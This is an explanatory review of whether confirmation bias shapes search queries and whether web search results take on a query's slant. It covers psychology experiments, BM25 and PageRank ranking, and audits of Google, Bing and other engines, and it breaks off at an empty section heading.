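# Search Ranking and Confirmation Bias: Evidence from Web and Academic Search

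## What is confirmation bias, and how does a search engine decide what comes first?

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, notice or credit evidence that fits what one already believes. A search engine is a program that keeps a catalogue of pages and returns a list of them when someone types a few words (a query). The results page is this list plus anything else the engine puts around it. Most engines order the list by relevance ranking, which puts the pages the program predicts will best match the query at the top.

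Confirmation bias can affect search results through the query, because people choose the words and the engine matches them. Someone who suspects that coffee is bad for the heart may type "caffeine health risks", while someone who thinks well of coffee may type "caffeine health benefits". Both are directional queries, search phrases that lean towards one answer, and each tends to return pages that fit that answer. The worry is that a person can search in good faith, read the results, and still believe much the same as before.

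### Asking for a yes, and dismissing a no

Francis Bacon complained in 1620 that the human mind, once it has adopted an opinion, draws everything else in to support it. In the standard modern review, *Confirmation Bias*, Nickerson (1998) applies the term to both seeking and interpreting evidence, but mainly when people do not know they are being selective, unlike a lawyer who builds a one-sided case on purpose. Nickerson also reports the bias in people who have nothing at stake in the answer, which is harder to explain than bias that protects a cherished belief.

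Seeking and interpreting can come apart, and anyone studying search has to keep them apart.

Positive testing, the kind of confirmation bias that involves seeking evidence, means checking an idea by looking at cases where you expect the answer "yes". The psychologist Peter Wason demonstrated it in 1960 with a number puzzle, which Klayman and Ha (1987) use as the starting point for their analysis in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*. Wason told people that the triple 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule he had in mind and let them propose other triples to work out the rule. A typical guess was "increasing by 2", and people who tested it with triples like 6, 8, 10 heard "yes" every time. The rule was "increasing numbers", so no triple that fitted the guess could show that the guess was too narrow. Trying 2, 4, 7 would have shown it, because that triple fits the rule but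 not the guess.

Klayman and Ha deny that this habit is a bias in itself, and think it a rather good all-purpose rule of thumb. Suppose the rule had been "consecutive even numbers". The guess "increasing by 2" is then too broad, and a positive test such as 1, 3, 5 gets a "no" that reveals the mistake, while triples that do not increase by 2 would never reveal it. Whether positive testing misleads depends on how the guess relates to the true rule, which the person testing does not know.

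Typing "caffeine health risks" to find out whether caffeine is risky is a positive test. The approach seems sensible, but the results it returns can be a problem. Snyder and Swann (1978), in *Hypothesis-Testing Processes in Social Interaction*, asked 58 women at the University of Minnesota to find out whether a stranger was an extravert or, in the other half of the experiment, an introvert. Each chose 12 questions from a list of 26. Those testing for extraversion tended to choose questions about livening up parties, while those testing for introversion tended to choose questions about what the stranger disliked about loud parties. In a later round, the pattern held even when participants learned that only 7 of the 30 members of the stranger's sorority were extraverts. A 25-dollar prize for the most informative set of questions did not change it either. Only two of the thirty participants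 competing for the prize planned to ask equal numbers of the two kinds of question.

Snyder and Swann also let 40 pairs of students go through with the interviews. Twelve judges then heard only the answers, without knowing what the interviewers had been testing. They rated the people questioned about extraversion as more extraverted, confident, poised and energetic than the people questioned about introversion. The questions had produced this difference, since who got which questions was decided at random. Most people can recall a party they enjoyed and one they wanted to leave, and will describe whichever they are asked about. Similarly, the web holds material for both sides of most disputed subjects, and a one-sided query will find some for its side. But Snyder and Swann gave their participants a hypothesis to test, so the experiment does not show whether people's own beliefs influence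 the words they type.

Biased assimilation is the interpreting kind of confirmation bias, in which people see contrary evidence and discount it. The psychologist Stafford, in *Confirmation bias in search*, would reserve the term "confirmation bias" for the seeking kind, but admits this is a lost cause. The classic demonstration of biased assimilation comes from Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*. From a survey of 151 Stanford students, they picked 24 firm supporters and 24 firm opponents of capital punishment. Each student read two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding the reverse. On a persuasiveness scale from −8 to 8, supporters rated the pro-deterrence study 1.4 and the other −1.8, while opponents rated them −2.1 and 0.1. The students also reported that the mixed evidence had strengthened their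 original views, by 1.5 points for supporters and 1.7 for opponents. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, later studied how this discounting happens and found that people spend longer on arguments that go against their views and work harder to refute them.

The claim that mixed evidence drives people apart has not held up well. Every student in 1979 saw both studies, so there was no comparison group. In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, the political scientists Guess and Coppock (2018) ran three experiments on just under 4,000 people, on gun control, the minimum wage and capital punishment, and randomly assigned the information each person saw. One condition repeated the 1979 procedure with 118 people and again found lopsided ratings and self-reported drifting apart. But people can still learn from a study they rate poorly.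 When Guess and Coppock compared people who had seen different evidence, 23 of their 24 estimates were in the direction of the information, for supporters and opponents alike, and 11 were statistically significant.

How much people learn from the evidence depends on what they are asked. When the question was whether executions deter crime, reading two reports in favour rather than two against made a difference of about one point on a seven-point scale, among both supporters and opponents of the death penalty. When the question was whether they favoured the death penalty, the difference was 0.7 of a point among supporters and only 0.2 among opponents. Real polarisation does occur, but Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, found it infrequent. *Confronting core issues*, a newer experiment that used the language model GPT-3 to write arguments against each participant's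 most deeply held positions, found it only when the arguments were contentious and vitriolic.

A search engine could respond to confirmation bias by broadening its results, for example by answering "caffeine health risks" with pages on the benefits of caffeine as well. This would help people whose only mistake was asking a narrow question much more than people who read the pages on benefits to find fault with them. Leung and Urminsky (2025) make this distinction in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*. They use "narrow search effect" to mean that people's beliefs shape their queries, which return matching results and so limit changes of mind. They expect broader results to help on the many topics where people want to know the answer, and to fail where people are set on resisting it. The findings on capital punishment give some reason to hope that people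 often do want to know the answer, at least on questions of fact.

### How the list gets its order

The large engines keep their exact recipes secret, but the general stages are no mystery.

Before anyone searches, a program called a crawler fetches pages, and the engine builds an index from them. Like the index at the back of a book, it lists the pages that contain each word, and it also records how often the word appears on each page. For the query "caffeine health risks", the engine looks up three of these lists, so it doesn't have to read the web again. If the engine only matches words, it excludes any page that contains none of the three at this stage.

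Next comes a score for each remaining page. The best-known formula for it is BM25, also called Okapi weighting after the system that first used it. The textbook account in Stanford NLP's *Okapi BM25* builds it up from three ideas: rare words should count for more than common ones, a page that uses a word repeatedly is probably about it, and long pages should not win merely by being long. Put together, the score of page *d* for query *q* is

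$$\text{score}(q,d)=\sum_{t \in q}\log\frac{N}{n_t}\cdot\frac{(k_1+1)\,f_{t,d}}{k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{L_d}{L_{avg}}\right)+f_{t,d}}$$

The formula adds up a score for each word *t* in the query. The logarithm measures how rare the word is, where *N* is the number of pages in the collection and *n* is the number that contain the word. This is the simple form used in Zhang's (2025) *Lecture 4* at Texas A&M. A word that appears on every page scores log 1, which is zero. In the fraction, *f* is the number of times the word occurs on the page, and the two *L*s are the length of the page and the average page length in the collection.

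Engineers can still adjust two constants. The constant *k₁*, usually between 1.2 and 2, controls how quickly repeating a word stops adding to the score. The fraction rises with each mention but never exceeds *k₁* + 1. The constant *b*, between 0 and 1, controls how much the score is adjusted for page length. Word counts overstate a long page's relevance if the page is padded, but not if it covers more material. The formula doesn't distinguish these cases, so engineers usually set *b* between the two extremes.

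In a made-up collection of a million pages, "caffeine" appears on 10,000 pages, "health" on 100,000, and "benefits" and "risks" on 50,000 each. Two pages on caffeine are both of average length, and they are equally accurate and well written. Both use "caffeine" ten times and "health" four times. One is mainly about benefits and uses "benefits" six times and "risks" once. The other uses "risks" six times and "benefits" once. With *k₁* at 1.2 and natural logarithms, each word contributes as follows.

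| | Page on benefits | Page on risks |
|---|---|---|
| "caffeine" | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| "health" | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| "benefits" | 5.5 | 3.0 |
| "risks" | 3.0 | 5.5 |
| Total for "caffeine health benefits" | 18.4 | 15.9 |
| Total for "caffeine health risks" | 15.9 | 18.4 |

Changing one word of the query made the two pages swap places, although the pages themselves stayed the same. The formula does not measure whether a page is true or fair. The two pages tie at 12.9 for "caffeine health" and at 21.4 for all four words together. Repeating a word can increase a page's lead only up to a limit. If the benefits page used "benefits" sixty times instead of six, it would gain only about one more point.

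Ranking web pages by word counts alone works poorly, partly because anyone can fill a page with the right words. Search engines therefore also use evidence about the page itself. PageRank, Google's original contribution, scores a page by the links that point to it, giving more weight to links from pages that are themselves well linked. Engines also give extra weight to words in a page's title and in the text of links to it, and try to judge the general quality of a site. In the example, suppose the page on risks belongs to a much-cited hospital and gets 3 extra points for that. It then comes first for both queries, by 18.9 to 18.4 for "benefits" and by a wide margin for "risks". Such signals can override the query's wording if good pages differ enough in standing, but when both sides have reputable pages, the wording again determines which comes first.

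The last step is learned reordering. The fast formula picks out a few hundred candidates, and a slower model puts them in their final order. Engineers train that model on past queries, using paid raters' judgements about which results served the query well and, commonly, records of what people clicked. A rater who sees the query "caffeine health risks" will mark a page about risks as a good result, so the training mostly teaches the model to favor pages that match the query's slant.

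### Matching by meaning

Newer systems can match a page to a query by meaning, even when the words differ. A language model turns the query and each page into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The engine then looks for pages whose lists are close to the query's. A page headed "Is coffee good for you?" can now rank high for "caffeine health benefits" even if it doesn't contain the word "benefits".

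Language models should make search results depend less on the exact wording of a query. Stafford suspects that word overlap used to slant results almost mechanically, since pages with the phrase "health benefits" necessarily overlap more with a query that contains it. Stafford also suspects that engines that use language models to find synonyms may return a better balance. Another reason to expect less slant is that language models learn meaning largely from context. Words such as "benefits" and "risks" appear in much the same contexts, so a model will usually treat a page about one as close to a query about the other.

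"Caffeine health risks" and "caffeine health benefits" mean different things. The better a search engine gets at interpreting meaning, the better it can tell which one a person asked for, and most people would consider it broken if it couldn't. Stafford accepts that searches for the ways something is great and the ways it is terrible should return different results, but he is less sure about yes-or-no questions. He asked Google whether Sheffield was a safe city and then whether it was an unsafe one, got opposite answers, and posted them on social media. People who tried the same searches told him they got no such difference. He had stopped at the first example that agreed with him. His remark about balance is also a conjecture, and he measured nothing, but the episode shows the risk of judging search engines from one striking pair of queries.

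### From belief to query and back again

What a person believes before searching (prior belief) influences their query. The query determines which results they see (exposure), and they choose some of those to open (engagement). What they read then shapes their post-search belief, which influences their next query.

In a simple linear model, the strength of the whole chain is the product of the strengths of its links. If each of the four links passed on half of the lean it received, one sixteenth would reach the end. A dramatic finding about a single link, such as two opposite queries sharing hardly any results, therefore does not establish how much people's beliefs change. Some effects also bypass links in the chain. People read titles and snippets without clicking, and a prior belief can influence which results a person opens and how much credit they give them, even when the query was neutral.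 Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell Me?*, summarise earlier research that similarly attributes bias in web search to how engines rank results, how they present them, and how people process what they see.

The chain works even if the engine does not know who is searching. Personalisation, by contrast, means giving people different results for the same query because of what is known about them, such as their location, past searches or logged-in account. It is the mechanism behind the popular idea of the filter bubble. Leung and Urminsky stress that one-sided exposure can persist without any targeting, because people with different beliefs type different words. An engine that treated everybody identically would still send the coffee lover and the coffee sceptic to different pages. Two people can also get different results for identical words without personalisation, for example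 because the engine updated its index between the two searches.

### Three things people mean by "amplify"

Critics often say that search engines amplify bias, but this can mean at least three different things, and evidence for one may not bear on the others. Slant is how far a query, a page or a results page leans to one side of a question. It can be scored from −1 to +1. For caffeine, −1 could mean wholly about the risks, 0 evenly balanced, and +1 wholly about the benefits.

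The mildest claim is that search results are as slanted as the query. If someone types a query with a slant of +0.8, the links on the results page also average +0.8. The engine has preserved the slant without increasing it, much as a librarian does when giving books against nuclear power to a reader who asks for them.

A stronger claim requires comparing the results with the pages that exist. Suppose 60 per cent of the decent pages on caffeine and health stress benefits and 40 per cent stress risks. If nine of the top ten results for "caffeine health benefits" stress benefits, the ranking over-represents that side. If 90 per cent of all the pages had stressed benefits, the same results would match the pages available. Outsiders can rarely count every page an engine could have returned, so they usually rely on an algorithm audit, a study that feeds controlled inputs to a system from outside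 and compares the outputs. Here, that means comparing the results for opposite queries and a neutral one.

The claim about people is that searching leaves a stronger link between prior and post-search belief than a neutral list of results would have left. Suppose coffee sceptics start at 3 on a seven-point scale of how healthy caffeine is, and coffee lovers start at 5. After searching in their own words, they are at 3.1 and 4.9, so the gap between them has shrunk from 2 points to 1.8. If they had all read the same neutral list instead, they would have ended at 3.4 and 4.6, a gap of 1.2. Neither group became more extreme, but searching preserved 0.6 points of disagreement that the neutral list would have removed. A study that measured beliefs only before and after searching would miss this effect, and might report that searching brings people together. Detecting it requires a comparison group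 that reads the neutral list, which the 1979 capital punishment study lacked.

It also requires deciding what "neutral" means. A list split evenly between the two sides is slanted when the evidence strongly favors one of them, although an even split is the easy choice.

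## Do people word their searches to fit what they already believe?

Snyder and Swann gave their students a hypothesis to test, whereas Leung and Urminsky started from beliefs people already held. They asked 768 people on Prolific, a website that pays research participants, what they thought about six topics and what they would type into Google to learn more. A research assistant who did not know the hypotheses rated the direction of each query from 1 to 7. For caffeine, 1 meant the query was more about health risks and 7 meant it was more about health benefits. Any rating other than 4 counted as directional.

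| Topic | Directional queries | Correlation between belief and query |
|---|---|---|
| Health effects of caffeine | 25% | 0.13 |
| Future gas prices | 16% | 0.23 |
| Future crime rates | 9% | 0.13 |
| Impact of nuclear energy | 17% | 0.19 |
| Coronavirus and the economy | 34% | 0.24 |
| Bitcoin and society | 13% | 0.21 |

On every topic, most people wrote neutral queries. All six correlations between people's beliefs and their queries are positive and statistically significant, so queries that weren't neutral tended to favour what the writer already believed. But the correlations are small. Squaring them shows that between under 2 per cent and just under 6 per cent of the variation in queries is associated with variation in beliefs.

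The neutral queries lower these figures because they carry no information about what the writer believes. Suppose the quarter of people who wrote directional queries about caffeine had about the same range of beliefs as everyone else, and their queries leaned about equally in both directions. The correlation among them would then be the overall 0.13 divided by the square root of their share, or 0.26. Out of 25 such people, about 15 would have written a query that leaned toward their own belief, and 10 a query that leaned against it.

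Some of the weakness may also come from how the queries were rated. In a later study, Leung and Urminsky had 751 people write search queries about caffeine and another 751 rate them, and the correlation was 0.22.

The survey's share of directional queries looks realistic, at least for caffeine. Leung and Urminsky collected 73 caffeine-related phrases that people type into Google at least a thousand times a month, and coders judged 26 per cent of them directional. This figure counts each phrase once, however often people search for it, so if the most popular phrases are neutral, the share of actual searches that are directional will be lower.

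People may not care much about a topic that a researcher picks for them. Leung and Urminsky therefore asked another 713 people to name a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about, say how healthy they thought it was, and write a search query about it. The correlation rose to 0.34. When asked why they had chosen those words, only 8 per cent of participants said they wanted to confirm what they believed. Excluding them lowered the correlation only slightly, to 0.31.

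Part of the rise may come from differences between the foods. Everyone in the caffeine searches asked about caffeine, but here one person could have named energy drinks and another blueberries. Someone who thinks energy drinks are harmless might still type "energy drink side effects" because the drinks have a reputation for being unhealthy. Pooling many foods could therefore produce a correlation between belief and wording even if belief didn't affect how people worded searches about the same food.

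### What a map of the states can and can't show

Leung and Urminsky also looked at real searches, using Google Trends, which reports how popular a search phrase is in each place. Between the American presidential election of November 2020 and Joe Biden's inauguration, people in states with a larger Republican vote share searched more for "Trump win" or "Trump won" relative to "Biden win" or "Biden won". The correlation was 0.53 across 51 data points.

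This figure is much higher than the survey figures, but the two kinds aren't comparable. Averaging over millions of people removes most individual differences, so correlations across places are usually stronger than correlations across individuals.

State totals also can't be used to tell who typed what. Republicans and Democrats in each state could have searched for "Trump won" equally often, with both doing so more in states where the neighbours and the local news were talking about a Trump victory. The map would look the same, even though a person's own politics had no influence on their query. Trump also did win the most Republican states, so someone who typed "Trump won Ohio" may only have been looking up the result in Ohio.

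The comparison is still useful because no researcher prompted these searches. It fits the idea that beliefs shape queries, but cannot establish that on its own.

### Picking a query from a list

*The search query filter bubble* (Ekström, Madison and colleagues, 2023) reports a much stronger link between individuals' beliefs and their queries, from a Swedish experiment in which participants did not have to write anything. The researchers composed ten search phrases on each of eight political topics. Sixteen people rated the phrases from 1 (left-wing) to 7 (right-wing), and the researchers kept six per topic that covered the range. In translation, the immigration phrases ran from "immigration a gain", rated 2.5, to "immigration repatriation", rated 6.1.

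Then 54 other people, with an average age of 23, picked one phrase from each set of six. The researchers told them to choose the one they found most interesting, meaning the one they would normally use. Afterwards they rated their feelings about each topic, and the researchers combined the ratings into a left-right score.

On seven of the eight topics, people further to the right politically chose more right-wing search phrases. Statistical models that combined the left-right score with age and sex explained between 12 per cent (on welfare benefits) and 39 per cent (on climate change) of the variation in choices, and the left-right score accounted for most of that.

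Islam was the exception because feelings about it hardly differed between left and right in this group, so a left-right score could not predict much. People who felt warmer towards Islam still chose more left-leaning phrases about it, with a correlation of 0.44 in absolute value. Across the topics, correlations between people's feelings about a topic and their choice of phrase on it ranged from 0.31 for the nuclear family to 0.75 for immigration. With only 54 people, each of these figures is rough, but most are well above any in the American surveys.

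The list probably accounts for much of the difference. It had no neutral phrase on immigration, so a person who would have typed "immigration 2021" had to take a side. Ekström and colleagues had first looked for real queries on Google Trends, but most were neutral, and they decided that these would not suit a study of polarising material. At least two participants said they might not have used any of the listed phrases. The researchers also point out that a phrase from one's own side may stand out in a list, even to someone who would never have thought of typing it.

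Reversing the earlier calculation gives an idea of how much this matters. Suppose the correlation is 0.5 when everyone has to choose a slanted phrase. If only 16 per cent of those people would have written a slanted phrase unprompted, and the rest something neutral, the correlation falls to 0.5 times the square root of 0.16, or 0.2, which is close to what Leung and Urminsky found. The Swedish and American participants may therefore have had similar preferences and differed mainly in how often they expressed them.

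Even when choosing searches from a list, people did not pick some that matched their own side. Nobody chose "feminism gone too far" or "arguments against abortion", although 25 of the 54 participants described themselves as more right-wing than left-wing.

In *How Beliefs, Knowledge, and Intuition Affect the Way We Search?*, Vziatysheva, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,070 Swiss citizens about an environmental proposal that went to a national vote in February 2025. They asked each person both to write search queries and to choose queries from a list. How people planned to vote was unrelated to the stance of their queries with either method. But when choosing from the list, people who doubted that humans cause climate change were more likely to pick queries against the proposal.

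Giving people a list of searches to choose from evidently does not always lead them to pick ones that fit their beliefs, but it can bring out a leaning that their own wording does not show. This also matters outside the laboratory, because search engines suggest searches as people type.

### Searching before a vote

Swiss citizens vote on national proposals up to four times a year, so they have a practical reason to look things up, and researchers can clearly measure which side they are on. In *Generic or Specific Search Terms*, Zumofen (2023) surveyed 728 people during one referendum campaign and 820 during another, and showed them mock Google pages. Few searched only for sources that shared their views, and their individual characteristics did not drive the terms they chose. But this is a strict test of one-sidedness, since someone can type "caffeine health risks" without trying to avoid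 all other views.

Few search queries took a side in a survey of 1,100 Swiss citizens. Vziatysheva, Makhortykh and colleagues (2024), in *Google, How Should I Vote?*, asked each person for three queries on each of two pension proposals, two months before the vote. One proposal would add a thirteenth monthly pension payment each year, and the other would raise the retirement age. Coders marked a query as positive if it praised a proposal or asked for arguments in its favour, and as negative if it did the opposite. Of the 6,427 usable queries, 412 (about 6 per cent) were positive or negative, 89.7 per cent were neutral, and 3.9 per cent asked about both sides.

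Supporters of a proposal were no more likely than opponents to write positive queries about it, and no less likely to write negative ones. With so few slanted queries, a weak link would be easy to miss, but a strong one should have been visible. People who expected a proposal to fail were more likely to write negative queries than people who expected it to pass (1.83 times the odds), but they were also more likely to write positive ones, which confirmation bias would not predict.

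The researchers suggest that pensions divide people less than immigration or abortion does. Another possible explanation is that a ballot proposal comes with an official name, and the neutral queries typically consisted of all or part of that name. Leung and Urminsky expect beliefs to matter less where shared, prominent cues determine what everyone searches for. Someone wondering about coffee has no official name to copy and has to decide what to ask.

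Stated voting intentions and hypothetical queries are only indirect evidence of real behaviour. For more direct evidence, Blassnig, Mitova and colleagues (2023), in *Googling Referendum Campaigns*, collected Google search histories from 128 Swiss voters who agreed to share them, covering the months before a vote in November 2021. The ballot had three proposals, one of them on the country's Covid-19 law. Participants rarely searched for any of them. Vziatysheva and colleagues reported 65 relevant queries in total, about one for every two people.

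Most of these real queries were neutral as well. But on the Covid-19 law, the most prominent of the three proposals, supporters typically looked for its benefits and opponents more often for its drawbacks, although the numbers were too small for a formal test. Blassnig and colleagues also found that the search terms people suggested in the survey differed from the ones in their histories, a problem that could affect any survey that asks people what they would type.

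### Slant without taking sides

Counting queries that are openly for or against something may miss subtler slant. A person can search for "help for refugees" or "cost of asylum" without saying whether immigration is good or bad, but the two queries are requests for different pages. In *Searching differently?*, van Hoof, Meppelink and colleagues (2024) had 1,994 people in the Netherlands write queries on immigration and climate change, then grouped the participants into types of searcher based on their queries.

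People's political positions were related to how they worded their searches, but not in the same way for immigration and climate change. Vziatysheva and colleagues report that people with a more positive attitude to immigration were more likely to frame their queries in humanitarian terms, while on climate change, wording was more closely related to how important people thought the issue was.

The Swiss pension survey contains a hint of the same thing. The worse people expected a proposal to be for them and their families, the more likely they were to ask about its consequences, such as how the state would pay for it. The effect was small, with the odds rising by about 11 per cent for each step down a five-point scale. Still, a neutrally worded question about who will pay can come mostly from people worried about the answer.

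Beliefs also affect what people choose to look up, though not always in the direction that confirmation bias would predict. In *How affect shapes online information seeking about political actors*, Puschmann and colleagues (2025) combined surveys with browser records from 1,863 people in Germany and found that both liking and disliking a politician predicted searching for that politician. In *Partisan search behavior and Google results in the 2018 U.S. midterm elections*, Trielli and Diakopoulos (2020) found that ideological groups can use different search terms for political candidates. Such differences do not necessarily mean that people are searching for agreement, since some people look up their opponents to see what they are doing now.

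### How strong is the link, and does it need intent?

When people write their own queries, the wording is weakly linked to their beliefs. Leung and Urminsky found this link on all six topics they assigned, which range from bitcoin to crime, so it is not limited to politics or health. But most people write neutral queries on most topics, and a familiar official name seems to be enough to remove the link, because supporters and opponents then type the same thing. The large figures come from making people choose among slanted phrases, so they are better evidence of which way people lean than of how often their own queries would show it.

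Few people say they intend to confirm a belief when they search. In the food study, 8 per cent did, as did between 5 and 11 per cent in three later studies by Leung and Urminsky that asked the same question. The true share may be higher, because people are not always aware of this motive or willing to admit it. But the participants in the food study had just named something they were unsure about, so there is little reason to think that most of them were secretly defending a position on it.

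Positive testing can explain the link without any such motive. People base the question on their belief, but they may be entirely willing to hear that the answer is no.

It is less certain that beliefs cause the difference in wording. Someone with a heart condition has reason both to think badly of caffeine and to ask about its risks, and would ask about them even if the belief had no influence on the query. Snyder and Swann avoided this problem by assigning hypotheses to participants at random, but the search studies measured beliefs people already held. A cleaner test would change people's beliefs about caffeine and then record how they word their searches.

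## Do web results take on the slant of the query?

A slanted query can narrow what someone reads only if the search engine returns slanted results. In Sweden, Google's results for political phrases tended to lean the same way as the phrases. In the United States, liberals and conservatives suggested different searches about election candidates, but Google returned largely the same websites for both. Both findings look sound, but the studies tested different kinds of query and measured different things.

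### Sorting printed results from left to right

For their second experiment, Ekström and colleagues entered their 48 Swedish search phrases, six on each of eight topics, into Google. They printed the top six links for each phrase on a sheet, leaving off the phrase. Fifteen people who had not rated the phrases then ordered the six sheets for each topic from most left-wing to most right-wing. Each sheet scored 1 to 6 according to its position, and the researchers averaged these scores.

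The correlation between the leaning of a phrase and the leaning of its results was 0.60. Squaring this gives the headline figure, that the phrases explained 36.3 per cent of the variation in the results. It does not mean that 36 per cent of the links were slanted. If you guessed that every sheet ended up in the middle, you would typically be wrong by about 1.2 places, compared with about 1.0 for the best straight-line guess from the phrase's rating. Using the rating would reduce your squared errors by 36.3 per cent, but the errors themselves by only about a fifth.

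The correlation varies widely between topics. Calculated from the published ratings, it is 0.98 for immigration, where the three right-wing phrases all produced more right-wing results than the three left-wing ones. It is only about 0.1 for abortion and 0.15 for climate change, and between 0.6 and 0.75 for the other five topics. Each correlation is based on only six phrases, so the exact values mean little, but the difference between immigration and abortion is large.

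Some phrases returned results that leaned the opposite way. Raters judged "raise fuel tax" fairly left-wing, yet it had the most right-wing results of the six climate phrases. Of the abortion phrases, "abortion lower time limit" was rated the most right-wing but had the most left-wing results. This is probably because an article attacking a proposal uses much the same words as an article supporting it. The phrase ratings may also account for some of the mismatch. People rated "arguments for abortion" almost as right-wing as "arguments against abortion" (4.9 and 5.4 on the seven-point scale), although the results for the two phrases were in the expected order.

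Sorting the sheets shows which results are further to the right, but not by how much. Even six almost identical sheets would have to be ranked from 1 to 6. The raters agreed closely with one another, so they could evidently see differences, but the experiment cannot show whether Google preserved, weakened or increased a phrase's slant.

### Different searches, same websites

Two weeks before the November 2018 American midterm elections, Trielli and Diakopoulos asked people in California, Ohio and Texas what they would type to find out about a Senate candidate in their state. They sorted the answers by whether the person was liberal or conservative, and ended up with 1,878 different queries about six candidates. The day before the election, they ran each query through Google in a browser with no search history and saved the ten links on the first page.

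They measured similarity with the overlap coefficient, which is the number of items two sets share divided by the size of the smaller set. It is 0 if the sets share nothing and 1 if the larger set contains everything in the smaller one. For the Democratic candidate in California, conservatives supplied 195 different queries and liberals 170, with 29 in common, an overlap of 0.17 (29/170). The conservatives' queries led to 1,056 different links and the liberals' to 838, with 365 in common, an overlap of 0.44. Across all six candidates, the overlap averaged 0.17 for queries and 0.45 for links.

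Google's results were thus more alike than the queries that produced them. When Trielli and Diakopoulos removed every query that both sides had used, the overlap in links fell by only 16 per cent on average. The similarity was greater when they counted websites instead of links. How often a site appeared in the liberals' results had a correlation of 0.985 with how often it appeared in the conservatives'. Sites that appeared for only one side made up 4.2 per cent of the liberals' results and 6.0 per cent of the conservatives'. Trielli and Diakopoulos call this a mainstreaming effect.

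The near-perfect correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because ten sites accounted for over half of the results for a typical candidate. When a few big sites appear that often for everyone, the correlation will be high however much the less common sites differ. The overlap of 0.45 also means that more than half of the links in the smaller set were not shared. A useful baseline would be a comparison between two random halves of the liberals, whose queries and links wouldn't match perfectly either.

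Few of the queries took a side, so Google had very little slant to remove. This is a bigger problem for applying the finding to confirmation bias. By the researchers' count, 54 per cent of the queries contained only general terms such as the candidate's name, the state or the year. Only 37 of the 3,680 queries were about whether a candidate was good or bad. Liberals were more likely to search for the California Democrat's positions and opponent, and conservatives for her background. They were looking for different facts, all of which a good profile of her would include.

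### Adding a politician's name

Poudel and Weninger (2025), in *Social and Political Framing in Search Engine Results*, tried to make neutral queries political by adding a politician's name. They took 57 topics from ProCon.org, a site that sets out both sides of public controversies, and searched for each one alone, with "Biden" added and with "Trump" added. They ran the searches in the news sections of Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo and collected all the results within ten hours in September 2024. They scored the results from −3 (extreme left) to +3 (extreme right), using the website Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings of news outlets.

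Adding "Trump" moved the results towards left-leaning outlets on all three engines, and adding "Biden" made no detectable difference. Google's sources were the least slanted overall. Poudel and Weninger suggest that the Trump result may arise because the engines may be balancing the query, or because news outlets may write most about the politicians they oppose. Ordinary relevance ranking would be enough for the second explanation, since if left-leaning outlets publish most of the articles that mention both gun control and Trump, a search for both will find those articles.

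Poudel and Weninger's wider conclusion, that ideologically driven queries worsen the bias in search results, goes too far. As they acknowledge, a query containing "Trump" is about a right-wing politician, and his opponents search for him too. The names did change the results, though. Poudel and Weninger also used a language model to compare headlines by meaning, and found that headlines generally varied more when the query included a politician's name, especially on Bing and DuckDuckGo.

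Another audit from the same election, *Search engines in polarized media environment* (Makhortykh, Rorhbach and colleagues, 2025), found a shift in the opposite direction. It used automated browsers to search Google and Bing from several American states for queries such as "donald trump" and "kamala harris". On both engines, the odds that a news link came from a right-leaning outlet were about 1.5 times as high for Republican names as for neutral election queries. But whichever party the query was about, roughly half of the news links came from left-leaning outlets and 15 to 35 per cent from right-leaning ones. *Auditing Google's Search Algorithm* (2024) similarly found that results leaned left for 64 of 81 political queries in the United States and Britain, and that this lean did not necessarily reflect the keywords.

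A leftward tilt that is the same for everyone is a separate problem from confirmation bias, because it would give right-wing readers more sources they disagree with. The tilt is also weak evidence of whether an article is favourable to the person it covers, which Makhortykh and colleagues did not measure. The two 2024 election audits may disagree because one searched for names alone and the other for names attached to issues. Even so, their disagreement is a good reason not to use an outlet's politics as a proxy for a page's slant.

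### Why the answers differ

Counting websites and reading pages can give opposite answers about the same search results. If a newspaper has published one article on how coffee disturbs sleep and another on how coffee drinkers live longer, a search for "caffeine health risks" might return the first and a search for "caffeine health benefits" the second. A count of websites would show that both searchers saw the same source, even though the articles they saw made opposite cases. Trielli and Diakopoulos found that results agreed much more on websites than on links, as one would expect if this sometimes happened. Ekström and colleagues had people look at the results, so their method could detect differences between pages on the same site.

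The type of query matters at least as much. Pages for and against a candidate both have to use the candidate's name, but people who favour sending immigrants home use the phrase "immigration repatriation" more than people who don't. A relevance ranking can therefore favour pages from one side by matching the words in the query. This effect will be weaker for phrases that both sides use, probably including "fuel tax".

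Search engines also differ in how much a query's wording outweighs a site's reputation. Rönnback, Emmery and colleagues (2025), in *Role of Search Engines in the Amplification and Suppression of LGBTIQ+ Polarization*, compared neutral queries such as "gay rights" with hostile ones such as "gay agenda" in Britain, France and Germany. They ran about 1,300 queries on Google, Bing, the Russian engine Yandex and the small British engine Mojeek, then checked the results against NewsGuard, a commercial database of website reliability ratings. The percentages below are the share of results from sites that NewsGuard had flagged for disinformation, for queries about topics rather than individuals.

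| Engine | Neutral queries | Hostile queries |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| Bing | under 0.5% | under 0.5% |
| Mojeek | 3% | 9% |
| Yandex | 2% | 14% |

The same change of wording made a large difference on Yandex and hardly any on Bing. Google's results also moved slightly to the right for hostile queries. Strict standards for sites can therefore keep out the worst material, but this evidence also comes from counting websites, so it can't distinguish a respectable newspaper's article criticising gay rights campaigners from one in the same newspaper defending them.

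Search companies have a further reason to favour particular sources on some sensitive subjects. Google says it is committed to giving voters timely and authoritative information. Perreault, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Misjudgement in Google Search Results*, ran 161 election queries from 786 places in the United States before the 2022 midterms, and government websites made up nearly 40 per cent of the ordinary results. Relevance could explain some of this, since government offices run elections and publish the polling hours. Whatever the cause, people who type different questions about how to vote will often end up on official pages. Government sites hardly appeared for the nine queries about abortion, however. Official sources can displace slanted pages when a question has an official answer, but most political arguments don't have one.

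Different queries also tend to return the same pages when a topic has few good ones. Trielli and Diakopoulos suggest that Google may have returned the same sites to everyone because only a limited number of websites write about a given Senate candidate, or because few of them meet Google's standards. If a topic has many good pages, the engine can fill a whole page of results with reputable sources from one side of the argument.

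### When only one side has written anything

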